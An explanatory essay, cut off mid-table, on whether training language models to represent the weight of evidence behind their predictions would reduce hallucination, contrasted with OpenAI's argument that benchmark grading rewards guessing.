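# Can hallucination be reduced by training language models to track the evidence behind their predictions?

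## What a language model's probabilities say and what they leave out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements in the same fluent, assured tone as true ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models." When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also answered wrongly when asked for his birthday. Inventing specific details like these is also called fabrication. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) distinguish such factual errors from failures of faithfulness, where the output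 contradicts the prompt or a document that the user supplied. The concern here is factual errors.

A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and the same probability can rest on thousands of examples in the training text or on almost none. Some researchers argue that models fabricate because this difference gets lost, and they propose training models to represent it. OpenAI instead blames training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Other critics doubt that the proposed training can work.

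### From scores to text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text (the context), the neural network computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores $u_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

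Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the softmax with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the softmax converts them into a next-token distribution of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four scores would not change these probabilities, because the extra factor of e⁵ cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores.

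The program writes by drawing one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appending it to the context, computing a new distribution and repeating. Developers often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and close to zero the program always picks the top token. The program picks a token at any temperature, so if a model spreads its probability over thirty birthdays, the program still outputs one of them, and everything after it builds on that date. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, so the program writes it only if it draws those tokens.

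The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model runs through an enormous body of text, and at each position the training program compares the model's distribution with the token that came next. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. In the example, it is 0.82 if the text went on with "all" and 2.53 if it went on with "that". The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty. For a given context, the average is lowest when the probabilities match the proportions in which different tokens followed it. So if the same token always followed a context, the loss-minimising output is a probability of 1 for that token, whether the context occurred once or a thousand times. Real networks do not store contexts separately, and their output for a rare one depends a good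 deal on its resemblance to others.

Pretraining makes a language model's probabilities trustworthy in one sense, which is calibration. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that models fresh from pretraining are well calibrated, even for whole answers. They sampled many answers to each question, used another model to group the ones with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. They explain the calibration by the training loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, slightly lowering the probability of the favoured answer in all those cases would reduce the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement.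 Calibration broke down in models that developers had trained further, with rewards, to follow instructions, and when models reasoned step by step before answering.

### A low probability without any doubt about the fact

A common summary of a distribution is its entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The four-word distribution above has an entropy of 1.75 bits, out of a possible 2. High entropy, or a low probability on the chosen token, is not a dependable sign that a model's statement is unreliable. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which uses a stronger model to sort a weaker model's uncertainty, explains why with two sentences about lakes.

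Suppose a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" after giving "Finland" a probability of 5%. The only right answer is Sweden, so the low probability is a sign that the claim may be wrong. Now suppose it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", again with a probability of 5% on the last word. The other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" or "people", all compatible with the lakes being beautiful. In this case the probability is low because the sentence could end in many ways, which is no reason to doubt the claim. A filter that flags every token with a probability of 5% would flag both sentences.

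The uncertainty about "lakes" is aleatoric: it comes from real variety in what could follow, and more training data would not remove it. The uncertainty about "Finland" is epistemic. It comes from the model's lack of knowledge and would shrink with more evidence. Kang and colleagues give the standard way to write the split. Imagine many candidate models, all compatible with the training data, and average their predictions. Then

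$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average entropy of the candidates} + \text{their disagreement}$$

where the middle term is the aleatoric part and the last term, which information theorists call the mutual information, is the epistemic part. Say one candidate is certain of "Sweden" and another is certain of "Finland". Their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, neither candidate has any entropy of its own, and the whole bit is epistemic. If instead both candidates divide their probability evenly between "lakes" and "landscapes", the average is again an even split with 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. Someone who sees only the averaged distribution cannot tell which case they are in.

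The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less sharp than the formula suggests. Ahdritz and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as lying "in the eyes of the beholder", since a larger model may have learned what a smaller one has not. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) argues that the two-way split is too crude for text and proposes a two-dimensional scheme instead. Uncertainty about an ambiguous question, for example, is hard to classify because more training text cannot settle what the user meant, but a clarifying question can.

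### Two coins

The amount of evidence behind a distribution is easiest to see with coins. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, compare two records of tosses. One coin has landed heads once in 2 tosses and the other 20 times in 40. Take an observer who starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every rate of heads between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely beforehand. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, this observer should predict heads on the next toss with probability

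$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The predicted probability of heads is 2/4 for one coin and 21/42 for the other, so both are 0.5. If each coin then lands heads once more, the prediction for the barely tested coin rises to 3/5, or 0.6, while the prediction for the other rises only to 22/43, or about 0.512.

Li and colleagues distinguish the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. Hill (2019) illustrates this old distinction with two urns, one sampled twice and the other a million times, and credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with noticing that two bodies of evidence can have the same balance but different weights.

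A single probability for heads is a first-order distribution, which expresses uncertainty about which outcome will occur. Recording the weight requires a second-order distribution, which spreads probability over the possible rates of heads. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) formally define it as a distribution over distributions in *probly*, a software package for such methods. For two outcomes, the usual choice is the Beta distribution. With a uniform prior, its two parameters are the number of heads observed plus one and the number of tails observed plus one.

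| | 1 head in 2 tosses | 20 heads in 40 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order distribution | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(21, 21) |
| Mean (the prediction for heads) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concentration (sum of the parameters) | 4 | 42 |
| Standard deviation of the rate of heads | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Epistemic part of the 1 bit of entropy | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Prediction after one more head | 0.6 | 0.512 |
| Prediction after 16 more tosses with 12 heads | 0.70 | 0.57 |

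The concentrations are 4 and 42, where the tosses number 2 and 40, because the prior itself contributes 2.

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to any number of outcomes, so it can cover a whole vocabulary. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ for each token. The sum of the parameters is the concentration $S$, which the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) calls the precision, and the mean probability of token $i$ is $m_i = \alpha_i / S$. Observing token $i$ once adds 1 to $\alpha_i$, and the mean moves by

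$$m_i \;\to\; m_i + \frac{1 - m_i}{S + 1}$$

so a larger $S$ makes for a smaller step. Take the four-word distribution from before as the mean. If $S$ is 10, one new occurrence of "that" lifts its probability from 0.08 to 0.16. If $S$ is 1,000, the same occurrence lifts it to 0.081.

The chance of drawing each token next is the mean, whatever the value of $S$, and a softmax outputs only the mean. Wang (2026) points out in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction* that the softmax's entropy therefore cannot distinguish a sharp prediction that training confirmed many times from an equally sharp extrapolation. Wang's own network has two outputs, one for $m$ and one for $S$. Adding the second output is easy, but nothing guarantees that it counts evidence in the way that Bayes' rule makes $S$ count tosses in the coin example.

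Well-calibrated forecasts can also leave out how much evidence they are based on. In a large stock of coins whose rates of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of those that have shown one head in two tosses will land heads on the next toss, and so will half of those that have shown 20 heads in 40. A forecaster who announces 0.5 for all these coins is perfectly calibrated, but the listener can't tell whether a forecast is based on two tosses or 40.

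Still, the probability itself partly reflects the amount of evidence. The rule gives 2/3 after one head in one toss, and 0.999 after a thousand heads in a thousand tosses, so an observer who follows it needs a lot of evidence to become extremely confident. A language model has no such rule built in. How far its probabilities are from certainty when evidence is thin depends on how it generalises from other contexts, and a familiar sentence pattern could well keep a probability high even when the particular fact hardly appears in the training text.

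### Scoring a measure of confidence

Any proposed measure of evidence gives each answer a score, and the practical test is whether sound answers score higher than invented ones. Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right. Sorted from most to least trusted, the answers look like this:

| Confidence | Answer | Error rate among answers accepted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0 |
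| 0.8 | right | 0 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | right | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | wrong | 2/5 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. The right answer scores higher in five of them, and the exception is the pair with the right answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

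The AURC (area under the risk–coverage curve) suits a system that answers when its score clears a threshold and abstains otherwise. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, write it as

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most trusted answers. This is the average of the last column above, 0.197, and lower is better. With the two wrong answers at the bottom it would be 0.13, and with both at the top 0.71. It cannot reach zero, since the system must eventually accept the two errors. A model can therefore lower its AURC by ranking its answers better or simply by getting more of them right, which makes comparisons between models of different accuracy awkward.

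Neither AUROC nor AURC measures calibration. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which answers to withhold. Dividing every score in the table by ten would ruin the calibration but leave both metrics unchanged, because the answers would stay in the same order. Luo and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a model to abstain well should train for the ranking directly.

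An AUROC also means little unless the reader knows which two groups the score is supposed to separate. Kang and colleagues use it to measure how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang uses it to measure how well a score separates character strings that never occurred in training from those that did, and uses the AURC for errors. A score could be good at detecting unfamiliar text and bad at detecting mistakes, because a model can extrapolate correctly to a string that was not in its training data and be wrong about one that appeared there often.

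### Three questions about evidence weight

A next-token distribution does not include the evidence weight $S$, but its shape may vary with the amount of evidence, as the coin rule's probabilities do. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the weight users can recover from the probabilities or from the spread of repeated answers.

The softmax output shows only a small part of what a language model computes. The model's internal activations could contain a usable estimate of how well supported a prediction is, even though the output includes no such number. In that case, the task would be to read out the estimate, and training the model to produce one might add little.

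An evidence score would not reduce fabrication by itself. A model could attach an accurate score to every answer and still output the invented dissertation title, because it samples the next token from the mean probabilities alone. The system also has to respond to a low score by abstaining, searching or giving a different answer.

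## The argument that fabrication comes from a missing measure of evidence

A system can respond to thin evidence only if some part of it registers that the evidence is thin. Several groups of researchers think that language models fall short here, and that this helps to explain why they fabricate. No single paper sets out the whole argument, but together their claims support four premises:

1. At each step a language model outputs one probability distribution over the next token, which does not include the amount of evidence behind it.
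2. A sharp prediction that the training text confirmed many times can therefore look the same as an equally sharp extrapolation from other contexts.
3. The program draws a token and adds it to the context with no mark of how well supported it was.
4. The model conditions on that token as it does on any other, so later text builds on a guess in the same way as on an established fact.

According to this argument, invented details come out as fluently as true ones because nothing in the process distinguishes them, and a model trained to track its evidence would fabricate less. For example, the training text may have stated one person's date of birth a thousand times, while the model extrapolates another's from people with similar names and careers. The model can give both dates the same probability, and once it has written either one, it will work out an age from it.

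### Support for the premises

Wang states the first two premises together: "Predictive confidence and evidence strength are distinct." In Wang's small character-level models, entropy was no better than chance at distinguishing strings that had occurred in training from strings that had not. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) imagine one question that occurred three times in training, once each with the answers a, b and c, and another that occurred 3,000 times, 1,000 times with each answer. In both cases each answer ends up with a probability of one third, so the probabilities don't show the difference in evidence. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the output softmax, which keeps the relative strength of the logits but discards their absolute strength. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026)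 gives the same explanation.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) give two possible explanations for a sharp distribution. It may reflect good evidence for a single answer. It may also be an accident of fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), when the data leaves several answers open and the model ends up favouring one.

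These researchers mean different things by evidence. Ma and colleagues mean how often similar cases appeared in a model's training data. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) means support in the current conversation, such as a retrieved passage, a calculation or a citation. It identifies the failure as text that comes from learned patterns but reads as if it had such support. A model could track perfectly what the conversation supports and still have no record of how often a fact occurred in training.

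On the third premise, *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how standard generation samples a token and then discards the distribution it came from. Its method feeds the model a blend of both instead. This improved results in mathematics, programming and doctoral-level questions without retraining, so the discarded information has some use. But the blend restores only first-order probabilities, which don't show whether a prediction is based on three observations or 3,000.

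*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the best evidence for the fourth premise. Chakrabarti used an AI system with web search to check the claims in long answers by models of different sizes. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Difficult topics alone could produce this pattern, but it remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both kinds of claim.

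Chakrabarti also tracked the models' entropy through each answer. Entropy jumped at the first invented claim and fell by half within one token, while the disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. The output therefore soon looks normal again, although the text now builds on an invented claim.

### Attention as the culprit

Ji, Song and Huang (2025), in *Credal Transformer*, think the loss happens much earlier, inside the network. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads gather information from other positions in the text. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ it can draw on, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The weights always add up to 1, even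 if none of the positions is a good match.

Ji and colleagues call the effect "Artificial Certainty". In their view the softmax collapses ambiguous scores into a single distribution in every layer, and the losses build up until the network makes confident predictions about fabricated content. They propose to treat the scores as amounts of evidence instead. For a sequence of $L$ positions, their credal attention computes

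$$e_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = e_{ij} + 1$$

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}}, \qquad U_i = \frac{L}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}}$$

The values $\alpha_{ij}$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible attention weights. Its mean, $\hat{a}_{ij}$, replaces the softmax weight, and $U_i$ measures the uncertainty. With no evidence, every $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1, all positions get equal weight and $U_i$ is 1. As evidence accumulates, $U_i$ falls towards 0 and the weights approach those of the softmax.

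Here is the calculation for two sets of scores over three positions:

| | Scores (2, 0, 0) | Scores (0, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax weight of the first position | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Evidence $e$ | 7.39, 1, 1 | 1, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Dirichlet parameters $\alpha$ | 8.39, 2, 2 | 2, 1.14, 1.14 |
| Sum of the parameters | 12.39 | 4.27 |
| Credal weight of the first position | 0.677 | 0.468 |
| Uncertainty $U$ | 0.24 | 0.70 |

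The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same in both columns. Credal attention also depends on how high the scores are. As in the rule for coins, the added 1 moves the weights towards an even split, but has less effect as the evidence grows.

The name "credal attention" is a little misleading, because the method uses a Dirichlet distribution and not a credal set. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open, together with all their weighted mixtures. Manchingal and colleagues build one from five fine-tuned versions of a model and take the lowest and highest probability that any version gives to an answer. A Dirichlet distribution rules out no attention weights and only makes some more likely than others. Credal attention then passes on only the mean, so the next layer still receives a single weighted average. Ji and colleagues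 mainly use $U$ separately, at the output, to decide whether the model should answer.

### What would make a score count as evidence?

Someone watching coin tosses adds 1 to the evidence count for every toss. In credal attention, $e$ is the exponential of a score that the network computes, so training would have to make high scores go with plentiful evidence. Ji and colleagues describe no term in the training loss that does this, and say only that standard optimisation methods can train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the scores so that the resulting weights give the best predictions. If copying a name from one earlier position helps, training raises that position's score until its weight is large enough, whether the name is famous or occurred only once.

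Sharp weights in turn force $U$ down, because every $\alpha$ is at least 1. Wang proved a bound for Dirichlet parameters of this kind. For one of three positions to get a weight of 0.9, the parameters must add up to at least 20, so $U$ can be no higher than 0.15. A head with credal attention therefore cannot represent a sharp preference with little evidence behind it, which is the case the missing-evidence argument is about. Because $e$ doesn't count anything, a defender cannot justify this limit by saying that thin evidence ought to make the weights less sharp, as it does for coins.

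$U$ can also be low when positions tie. Since the parameters sum to $L$ plus the total evidence, $U$ equals $1/(1+\bar{e})$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average evidence per position. Three scores of 2 give a $U$ of 0.12, half the value for the scores (2, 0, 0), even though the head has no preference among the three positions. By Ji and colleagues' formula, strong conflicting evidence leads to a narrow Dirichlet distribution centred on an even split, although they write that conflicting evidence leads to a diffuse one.

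An attention score compares positions within the current text. A high score between the word "birthday" and a person's name earlier in the sentence means that the head draws information from the name. The score has no obvious connection to whether the training text ever gave that person's date of birth. Later layers might combine many such scores into something more informative, but it would take an experiment to show that they do.

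### What the Credal Transformer has shown

Ji and colleagues trained a small classifier with credal attention on artificial sequences that followed a noisy pattern. They then measured the average uncertainty in its final layer for three kinds of input:

| Input | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Sequences with the familiar pattern | 0.0415 |
| Unfamiliar random sequences | 0.1378 |
| Nonsense sequences from a different random source | 0.1953 |

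The average scores fall in the predicted order. But Ji and colleagues report neither the spread of the scores nor an AUROC, so it is hard to know how reliably the score would identify a single random sequence. They also give no results for a standard transformer on the same sequences, and the entropy of its output might have separated them too. Even if the score does detect unfamiliar patterns, it may not detect false statements.

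The design is cheap. Inference took 4.4% longer than with standard attention and each training step took 11.6% longer.

Ji and colleagues write that standard models often invent answers to unanswerable questions, while the Credal Transformer can abstain and so greatly reduce confident errors. This is their most important claim about fabrication, but they give no figures for it and do not name the datasets. They acknowledge that they have not fully explored long, open-ended writing and that scaling to models with 100 billion parameters or more needs further study. No replication or larger test appears to have been published. Manchingal and colleagues mention the design among related work but do not include it in their experiments.

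The Credal Transformer is a clear proposal with very little evidence behind it. The missing-evidence argument as a whole should not be judged by it, because the argument does not depend on attention. The output softmax would discard the overall level of the logits even if every attention head perfectly preserved information about the amount of evidence.

### Evidence in the output scores

Ma and colleagues try to recover the evidence from the logits without retraining the model. They use the largest few logits at each step as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This works only if ordinary training already makes the level of the logits meaningful, which they try to show with a derivation. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss as the sum of a loss from evidential training and a second term, which they interpret as limiting the size of the logits.

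The derivation does not establish this, because the terms it adds cancel out. The loss is still $-\ln p$, which depends only on the differences between logits. The slope of the loss is $p_i - 1$ for the logit of the correct token and $p_i$ for every other logit, and these slopes add to zero. Training on this loss pushes logits apart but does not directly raise or lower them all together. Their overall level could still come to reflect familiarity through how a network's weights develop, but this has to be tested.

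Tests so far have had mixed results. Ma and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their score separated right answers from wrong ones better than entropy did in all six Llama models they tested, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80 against 0.64 to 0.73. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, then tested the method on three other models and three sets of questions. It did better than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in three of the nine combinations and worse in the other six. With Google's Gemma3-12B, it did much better on TruthfulQA (0.790 against 0.545) and much worse on trivia questions (0.611 against 0.806).

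Zhou and colleagues also found that a false sentence in the prompt can produce very high logits. They asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. Without any context, the top logit was 30.62, for "Joe". After they added a sentence saying that Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the top logit was 45.28, for the first token of "Oliver". Since a single false sentence from the user can produce a high logit, the logit does not measure how much support an answer had in training. This is true even if the prompt counts as evidence and the model was right to respond to it.

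### Does the conclusion follow?

The first premise is true, but it concerns one output at a time. A language model is a function that gives a distribution for every possible context, and the weight of its evidence can show in how the distribution changes when the context does, just as one more head moved the prediction for the barely tested coin much further than for the other. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose to measure uncertainty in a similar way. For a question $X$, an answer $Y$ and some additional context $C$, the reducible part of the uncertainty is

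$$H[P(Y \mid X)] - \mathbb{E}_{C}\, H[P(Y \mid X, C)]$$

which is the entropy of the answer before the new context minus the average entropy after it. For the barely tested coin, one more toss reduces the entropy of the next prediction by 0.029 bits. For the other coin the reduction is 0.0004 bits. So two models with identical answers can differ in a quantity that anyone could measure by asking again with more context, although the Oliver Trump example is a warning that language models are not ideal observers of coins. Zhou and colleagues found many questions that the models mostly answered correctly until a misleading passage made them mostly wrong. A big change of answer is not proof that the original evidence was thin.

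The third premise is also weaker than it looks. The sampled token doesn't show how well supported it was, but attention heads at later steps also use the internal vectors from earlier positions, including the position where the network predicted that token. If those vectors encode how well supported the prediction was, the network could take that into account in later text.

As for the second premise, many fabrications are not sharp predictions. A chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, which suggests that its probability was spread over many possible titles. Ordinary first-order uncertainty would have been enough to flag those answers as unreliable. A separate measure of evidence is most useful for false answers that a model gives repeatedly and with high probability.

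Experiments by Manchingal and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a single distribution loses. They fine-tuned five versions of Gemma-2-9B on the same data with different settings and compared two scores for detecting the model's errors. One was the entropy of the average of the five distributions, and the other was based on the lowest probability that any version gave to the answer. The second score had a higher AUROC on trivia questions without a supporting passage (0.833 versus 0.777) and on questions about a passage in a conversation (0.844 versus 0.806). On the other three sets of questions, the difference was 0.004 or less. Averaging therefore loses useful information in some cases, but the entropy of the averaged distribution already detected errors well above chance. These experiments measure disagreement among fine-tuned models, which is only a stand-in for the amount of evidence.

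A more serious doubt is whether models have the information at all. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that even a model's internal states often lack the information needed to reliably separate true answers from false ones. They note that detectors trained on those states generalise poorly to new kinds of questions, and they cite an experiment in which models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules but not their hallucinations. If they are right, a second output for evidence would have no information to use. Supporters of evidence training can answer that nobody had trained these models to track their evidence, so the absence might come from their training rather than a fixed limit. Only training with an explicit evidence target, as Wang attempts, can test that answer.

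Even an accurate measure of evidence would not change what a model writes unless some further rule used it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes language models that can assign probability to sets of tokens, which lets them separate two cases that an ordinary distribution can't. Probability on the set {baseball, basketball} represents uncertainty about which word is right, whereas equal probabilities on the separate words mean that both are plausible. To write the next token, however, the program converts the result back into a single distribution, which gives each word a probability of one half in both cases.

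In Chakrabarti's experiment, a program intervened during sampling after the first invented claim in an answer. It shifted the model's distribution away from tokens on which the model and a stronger one disagreed more than usual. This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, depending on the model, which is good evidence that later fabrications partly depend on what the program samples after the first one. But the stronger model has to run alongside and supplies outside knowledge, so the experiment does not establish whether a model's own measure of evidence could have the same effect.

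Some fabrications do not seem to come from a lack of information. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer followed by a false explanation. ChatGPT could then identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. These are old models, and it may be easier to spot an error in a finished claim than to avoid it while writing. Still, a missing measure of evidence is a poor explanation for mistakes that the same model can recognise, because it leaves open why the model gave an answer before checking it.

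## The argument that models guess because training and tests reward it

The rival explanation is that models write things they could recognise as wrong because a guess sometimes earns points and "I don't know" never does. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech made the full case in a September 2025 paper. They argue that pretraining leaves models with errors on facts they could not have learned, even if the training text contains no mistakes, and that later training and testing give models no reason to abstain. Neither claim assumes that models lack a measure of the evidence behind their predictions.

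### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof starts from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is true. Call the set of true statements $V$ and the set of plausible false ones $E$. The researchers imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which is all true, and half are random picks from $E$. Any language model can take this test. It counts as judging a statement true if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, and false otherwise. They prove that

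$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model writes a false statement and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges. To get $\delta$, take all the statements above the threshold and compare the total probability that the model gives them with the total that the training text gives them. The difference is a measure of miscalibration.

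If a false statement clears the threshold, the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, so this misjudgement adds directly to $\text{err}$. If a true statement falls below the threshold, the probability it should have had went to other statements. Little of it can have gone to other true statements below the threshold, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The term $\delta$ covers what went to statements above the threshold, and the rest must have gone to false statements.

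Suppose the model has not learned a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as false. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound gives an error rate of at least 0.99725, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

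A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. "I don't know" would be the only string above the threshold, and the model would give it a probability of 1, while its probability in the training text is almost 0. This would make $\delta$ close to 1, and the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is small. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small for the same reason that it produces calibrated answers, which is that a simple rescaling would otherwise lower the training loss. A small $\delta$ is only a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every string the same probability would also have a $\delta$ of 0.

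### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, in that a model cannot work out one person's from another's. For such facts, OpenAI's paper relates the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training examples divided by the number of examples. Suppose the training examples are ten statements of birthdays, six for Einstein, two for a second person, and one each for two others. The singleton rate is 2/10. By an estimate of Alan Turing's, this is also roughly the chance that the next statement will be about someone not yet mentioned.

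With $N$ training examples, and $E_c$ for the set of wrong answers to question $c$, the bound is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%. The third term is 0.90 for ten thousand examples, which leaves nothing of the bound, but only 0.005 for a billion. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model must give a wrong birthday about 19% of the time or more.

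The unavoidable errors concern people the model never read about. The singletons, the facts it saw once, only help to estimate how often such people come up. The model can still get those facts right, because it can memorise a fact from a single occurrence. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala described the bound as the fraction of valid data that the model had not seen. The researchers also prove that an efficient algorithm can nearly match the bound. For birthdays, it errs as often as a model that recites every date it has read and picks a random date for everyone else.

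But a calibrated model of this kind gives each of those random dates a probability of 1/365, so any filter on first-order probability would catch them. The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained model produces false dates, but not why a model would give one of them a probability of 90%. Training after pretraining may be part of the reason. OpenAI's paper reprints charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards.

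Some errors are unrelated to rare facts. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. A count of training evidence would probably not have helped DeepSeek-V3.

### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

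Errors from pretraining need not remain in the finished model. A system that looked up answers in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still guess because of how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined are graded this way. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but the scoring guide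 may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

OpenAI illustrates the problem by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table below show what each model would have scored per 100 questions at different penalties for a wrong answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
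| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 points | −56 | −201 |

The model that makes almost three times as many errors scores higher on accuracy alone. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score lower than a program that always wrote "I don't know", so even the more cautious model answers too often by that standard.

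The comparison shows that accuracy scores can hide fabrication, but not that they cause it, because the two models differ in more than their willingness to guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations and claims only that they push developers towards models that guess. This is plausible, because guessing is the best strategy for a model trained with rewards for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones. But the paper reports no experiment that trains a model under two grading schemes to measure the difference, and Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Evidence that the incentive matters in practice has to come from experiments that reward abstention.

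### The confidence target

The researchers propose to add an instruction to each test question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering therefore raises the expected score exactly when $p$ is above the stated threshold $t$.

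| Target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at $p = 0.6$ | At $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
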